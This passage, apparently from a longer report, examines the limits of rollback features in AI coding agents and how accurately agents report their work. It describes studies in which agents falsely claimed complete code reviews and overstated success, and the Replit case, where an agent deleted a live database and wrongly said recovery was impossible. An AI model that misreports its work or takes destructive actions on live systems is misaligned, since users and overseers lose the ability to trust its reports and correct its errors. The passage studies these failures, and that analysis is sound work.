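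| Google's Agent Development Kit | Developers can "undo mistakes" | Developers must restore outside systems themselves | A list at the end of the page |
| Hermes | A "safety net" | None | – |

Replit accurately lists the database among the things that every checkpoint preserves, but a rollback doesn't restore it by default. A user who reads only the list could expect a rollback to recover lost customer records.

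Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the plainest warning, that checkpoints only cover file changes. Anthropic's separate checkpoint page lists several kinds of file change that a restore can miss, such as those made by terminal commands or by most subagents (helper agents that take on part of a task). The list doesn't mention remote systems, and someone who goes straight to that page after an accident could easily assume it is complete.

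Google says the model "effectively forgets" requests that the developer has rewound, but they stay in the log. The log can therefore still hold evidence of an external effect that the agent no longer sees.

These are mostly manuals for coding tools, so they naturally concentrate on files. But coding agents also push commits, call outside services and change live databases. A short warning beside the restore button would reach more people than a list at the bottom of a page.

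### When "restored" is true only of the files

After a successful restore, Hermes prints "Restored to checkpoint" and the checkpoint's identifier, and lists any files it skipped because the user had edited them. The command-line version of Claude Code's file rewind prints "Files rewound to state at message", followed by an identifier. Both messages are accurate. In the billing example, the employee who restored the 10:00 checkpoint would see a similar message, and the file would contain the old price, but the message would not mention the customer's email or the supplier's $500.

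Claude Code's rewind menu could be even more misleading if the agent hadn't edited any files. According to Anthropic, the menu shows the options for restoring code only when there are tracked file changes to revert. If the agent had only sent the email and made the payment, the menu would still offer "Restore conversation", which would remove both actions from the agent's conversation without undoing either.

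*Lost in Recovery* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers through the screen, uses a stricter test of recovery. A recovered state matches its target if the same later actions lead to the same outcomes from both. The 10:00 restore fails because paying the supplier's bill afterward would pay it twice.

After a restore, the agent can also be wrong about the files themselves. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the restore brings back malicious code from before a clean-up but keeps the agent's memory of a scan done after it, so the agent may release the code as verified.

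Hermes has two features that other products could copy. It refuses a full restore if the checkpoint contains a nested Git repository whose files it never saved, which prevents a false report of success. Its undo command rewinds only the conversation, but when checkpoints are on, it also lists the files that changed during the erased part, so the user knows those changes remain. A similar list could cover emails and payments if the software kept a record of them outside the conversation.

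*Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) examined 50 agent systems and found 128 public reports of people using their recovery features in real work. Only 19 of the reports described a full recovery, while 54 described a partial one and 45 a failure. Rollback fully recovered the work in 1 of 15 reports. People seldom write about a rollback that worked, so the true success rate is probably much higher. However, none of the 26 coding tools in the study offers compensation for external effects, and that finding doesn't depend on who chooses to post.

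Researchers rarely measure how well recovery works. Ding and colleagues found that 27 of the works in their survey have a rollback mechanism, but none of those reports how often recovery succeeds, how much state it loses or how much time and computing power it takes. Wu and colleagues have since measured failures after a restore, but mostly on tasks with few external effects.

### How accurately do agents report their work?

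An overclaim is a statement in an agent's report that contradicts the record of its actions, such as a claim to have read a file it never opened. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured overclaiming with a set of tests called OverclaimBench. They gave twelve models five review tasks, such as checking a payment service's code before release, and asked them to report how they had scoped the review. All the files fitted within each model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once.

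A file counted as read if at least one line found only in that file reached the model. The table shows what happened in the 1,140 runs.

| What the agent did | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 366 | 32.1% |
| Missed at least one file and disclosed the gap | 152 | 13.3% |
| Missed at least one file and didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% |
| Missed at least one file but claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% |

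The agents left the review incomplete in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of their reports on those incomplete reviews were misleading. The share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no more honest about incomplete reviews. In a separate experiment with six models, requiring the agents to use subagents made them read more files. But when a review was still incomplete, they hid the gap in 83 to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

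The false reports also concealed defects. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had read something from every file.

The 80.4% figure comes from tasks that Smyth and colleagues deliberately made demanding, because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so it isn't an error rate for ordinary work. They designed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. The result is strong evidence that agents often hide gaps in long, tedious reviews, but weaker evidence about short tasks.

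In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents and compared each with the agent's records. Of these reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the records supported, and 100 of those contained two or more. The conversations come from public projects whose developers had agreed to share their logs, so the rate may differ inside companies.

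The same study also covered a separate set of 339 claims from cases where a user challenged the agent and the agent admitted its mistake. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated its success. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the project's main repository instead of the contributor's fork that the pull request was based on, so the pull request wasn't updated. The user noticed only because the pull request still showed conflicts. In another case, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check had passed, but for the previous version, and the new one hadn't started.

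Both agents had done real work and seen a real sign of success, but the sign didn't apply to what the user had asked for. The same could easily happen in a recovery. An agent might force-push a cleaned history to the wrong repository, or cancel the wrong order, and truthfully report that the command had succeeded.

In the admitted cases, correcting such a report took another 4.3 user messages on average. The recorded working time averaged 12.7 minutes, with a median of 5.6.

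### Do these findings apply to recovery?

Neither study tested recovery, so applying their results to recovery reports is an inference. It is reasonable because checking every outside system after a rollback is much like reviewing a long list of files. Both tasks are tedious, and a reader can't tell from the summary which parts the agent skipped. Smyth and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that training may be part of the cause, since a grader who sees only a convincing report may reward a false claim of completion as much as a true one.

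*SecondChance* (2026) comes closer to testing recovery reports. This benchmark measures how agents recover from errors, including in simulated retail and airline tasks. To count as fully recovered, an agent must tell the user about the error, either before or after correcting it. A stricter version requires the agent to describe the error and get the user's explicit consent before correcting it. The benchmark rates the agent's closing report as absent, accurate, inaccurate or uncertain, but this rating doesn't affect whether the agent passes. An agent that discloses the error at some point can therefore pass even if its closing report is inaccurate.

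Agents may make some false reports because they are wrong about the state of the system. *Lost in Recovery* found that current computer-use agents lack the tendency and the ability to recover on their own. Even when models recovered more accurately, they sometimes perceived things that weren't there or lost track of the computer's state.

After a rollback, an agent can also give a false report without overclaiming. If the employee asks the agent after the 10:00 restore whether it has paid the supplier, it will probably say no. The bank's ledger shows the payment, but the agent's own record doesn't.

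Software that checks reports against an agent's record would miss this error. FaithDetector, a program of this kind built by Yang and colleagues, caught 87% of the unfaithful claims in their test, and 91% of its alarms were correct. But without the gateway log or the bank's records, it would have no evidence that the bill had been paid.

### An agent that wrongly ruled out a rollback

Agents can also make recovery look less complete than it is. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin was building for SaaStr, his community for software entrepreneurs. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin wrote on July 19 that the agent had told him a database rollback was impossible because it had destroyed all versions. He added that the agent was wrong and "the rollback did work".

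SaaStr gives the same account on its own site and puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. Both accounts are first-hand but come from Lemkin's side. According to NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted live data and said that Replit had backups that users could restore with one click. This supports Lemkin's claim that recovery was possible. The evidence for what the agent told him is his own posts.

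The agent contradicted Replit's documentation, which The Stack quoted as saying at the time that a rollback included database changes. SaaStr blames the error partly on the agent not having access to that documentation. Replit has since given it access.

In 2025, Lemkin's app used one database for both development and live data, which is probably why an ordinary rollback recovered the live records. Replit has since separated the two to keep its agent away from live data, so an ordinary rollback no longer restores the live database, which has its own recovery procedure. An agent that relied on the 2025 documentation would now make the opposite mistake of promising that an ordinary rollback would restore live data.

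The agent's confession was not a reliable account of the damage. Fortune (2025) quotes the agent as saying, "I destroyed months of work in seconds," but the records were recoverable. SaaStr writes that the false information nearly prevented the recovery. In the PocketOS case, Railway also recovered data that its stated rules had suggested was gone for good. A firm should therefore ask the provider directly before it gives up on lost data or starts rebuilding it by hand.

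### Does an undo button encourage risk-taking?

People might approve riskier actions if they think they can undo them. Cline's *Checkpoints* encourages this by telling users that they no longer need to review every change carefully before approving it, because with checkpoints the cost of a mistake "drops to nearly zero". It recommends approving file edits and commands automatically, then reviewing the final result.

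This is a company's advice, not a study of how people behave, so it doesn't show that restore features make users careless. To test that, researchers would need to give an undo button to some users at random and compare which actions the two groups approved.

Cline's advice is reasonable for edits to saved files, but a single command can push a commit or delete a cloud server. Anthropic separates the two risks more clearly, with checkpoints for file edits and permission settings for actions on remote systems. But in recent versions of Claude Code, the default setting for interactive sessions uses a classifier that reviews most actions and blocks risky ones without asking the user. If the classifier wrongly allows a remote action, a checkpoint won't reverse it.

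### What an accurate recovery report contains

An accurate recovery report would give every effect of the agent's work one of four statuses: restored, compensated, still in effect or unknown. Evidence about effects outside the recovery boundary has to come from the outside system. Suppose the gateway log in the billing example also shows a second email, to another customer, with no response from the mail service. At 11:30 the report might look like this.

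| Status | Effect | Evidence | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restored | Wrong price in the project file | The file matches the 10:00 checkpoint | Nothing |
| Compensated | Pushed commit with the wrong price | The hosting service shows a newer commit with the old price on the main branch | The faulty version in the history and in any downloaded copies |
| Still in effect | $500 payment to the supplier | The bank shows the payment but no refund | The supplier has promised a refund, so check the account again tomorrow |
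| Still in effect | Email to the first customer | The mail service's log shows that the customer's server accepted it | A correction, which the firm hasn't sent yet |
| Unknown | Email to the second customer | The gateway log shows a request but no answer | Check the mail service's delivery log before sending anything |

The payment stays under "still in effect" because the supplier has only promised a refund. It becomes "compensated" when the money reaches the firm's account. An agent that wrote "refunded" at 11:30 would make the same kind of mistake as the agent that reported "Done" after pushing to the wrong repository.

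The evidence also has to cover the specific action and time in question. Yang and colleagues recommend that a claim of success state which version it applies to, the conditions of the check, the record that supports it and anything still unverified. For a recovery, this means giving details such as a payment's reference number or a commit's identifier, along with the time of each check. A bank statement from 10:05 can't show whether the agent made a payment at 10:15. Yang and colleagues haven't tested whether reports in this form help people make better decisions.

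An agent that marks everything "unknown" makes no false claims, but its report is useless. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims would encourage them to leave out real progress. Each "unknown" should therefore come with the check that would settle it, as in the last row of the table.

It would be safer if ordinary software filled in the evidence column directly from the outside systems' records and the agent only explained the entries. The finished report, like the gateway log, should be stored outside the recovery boundary.
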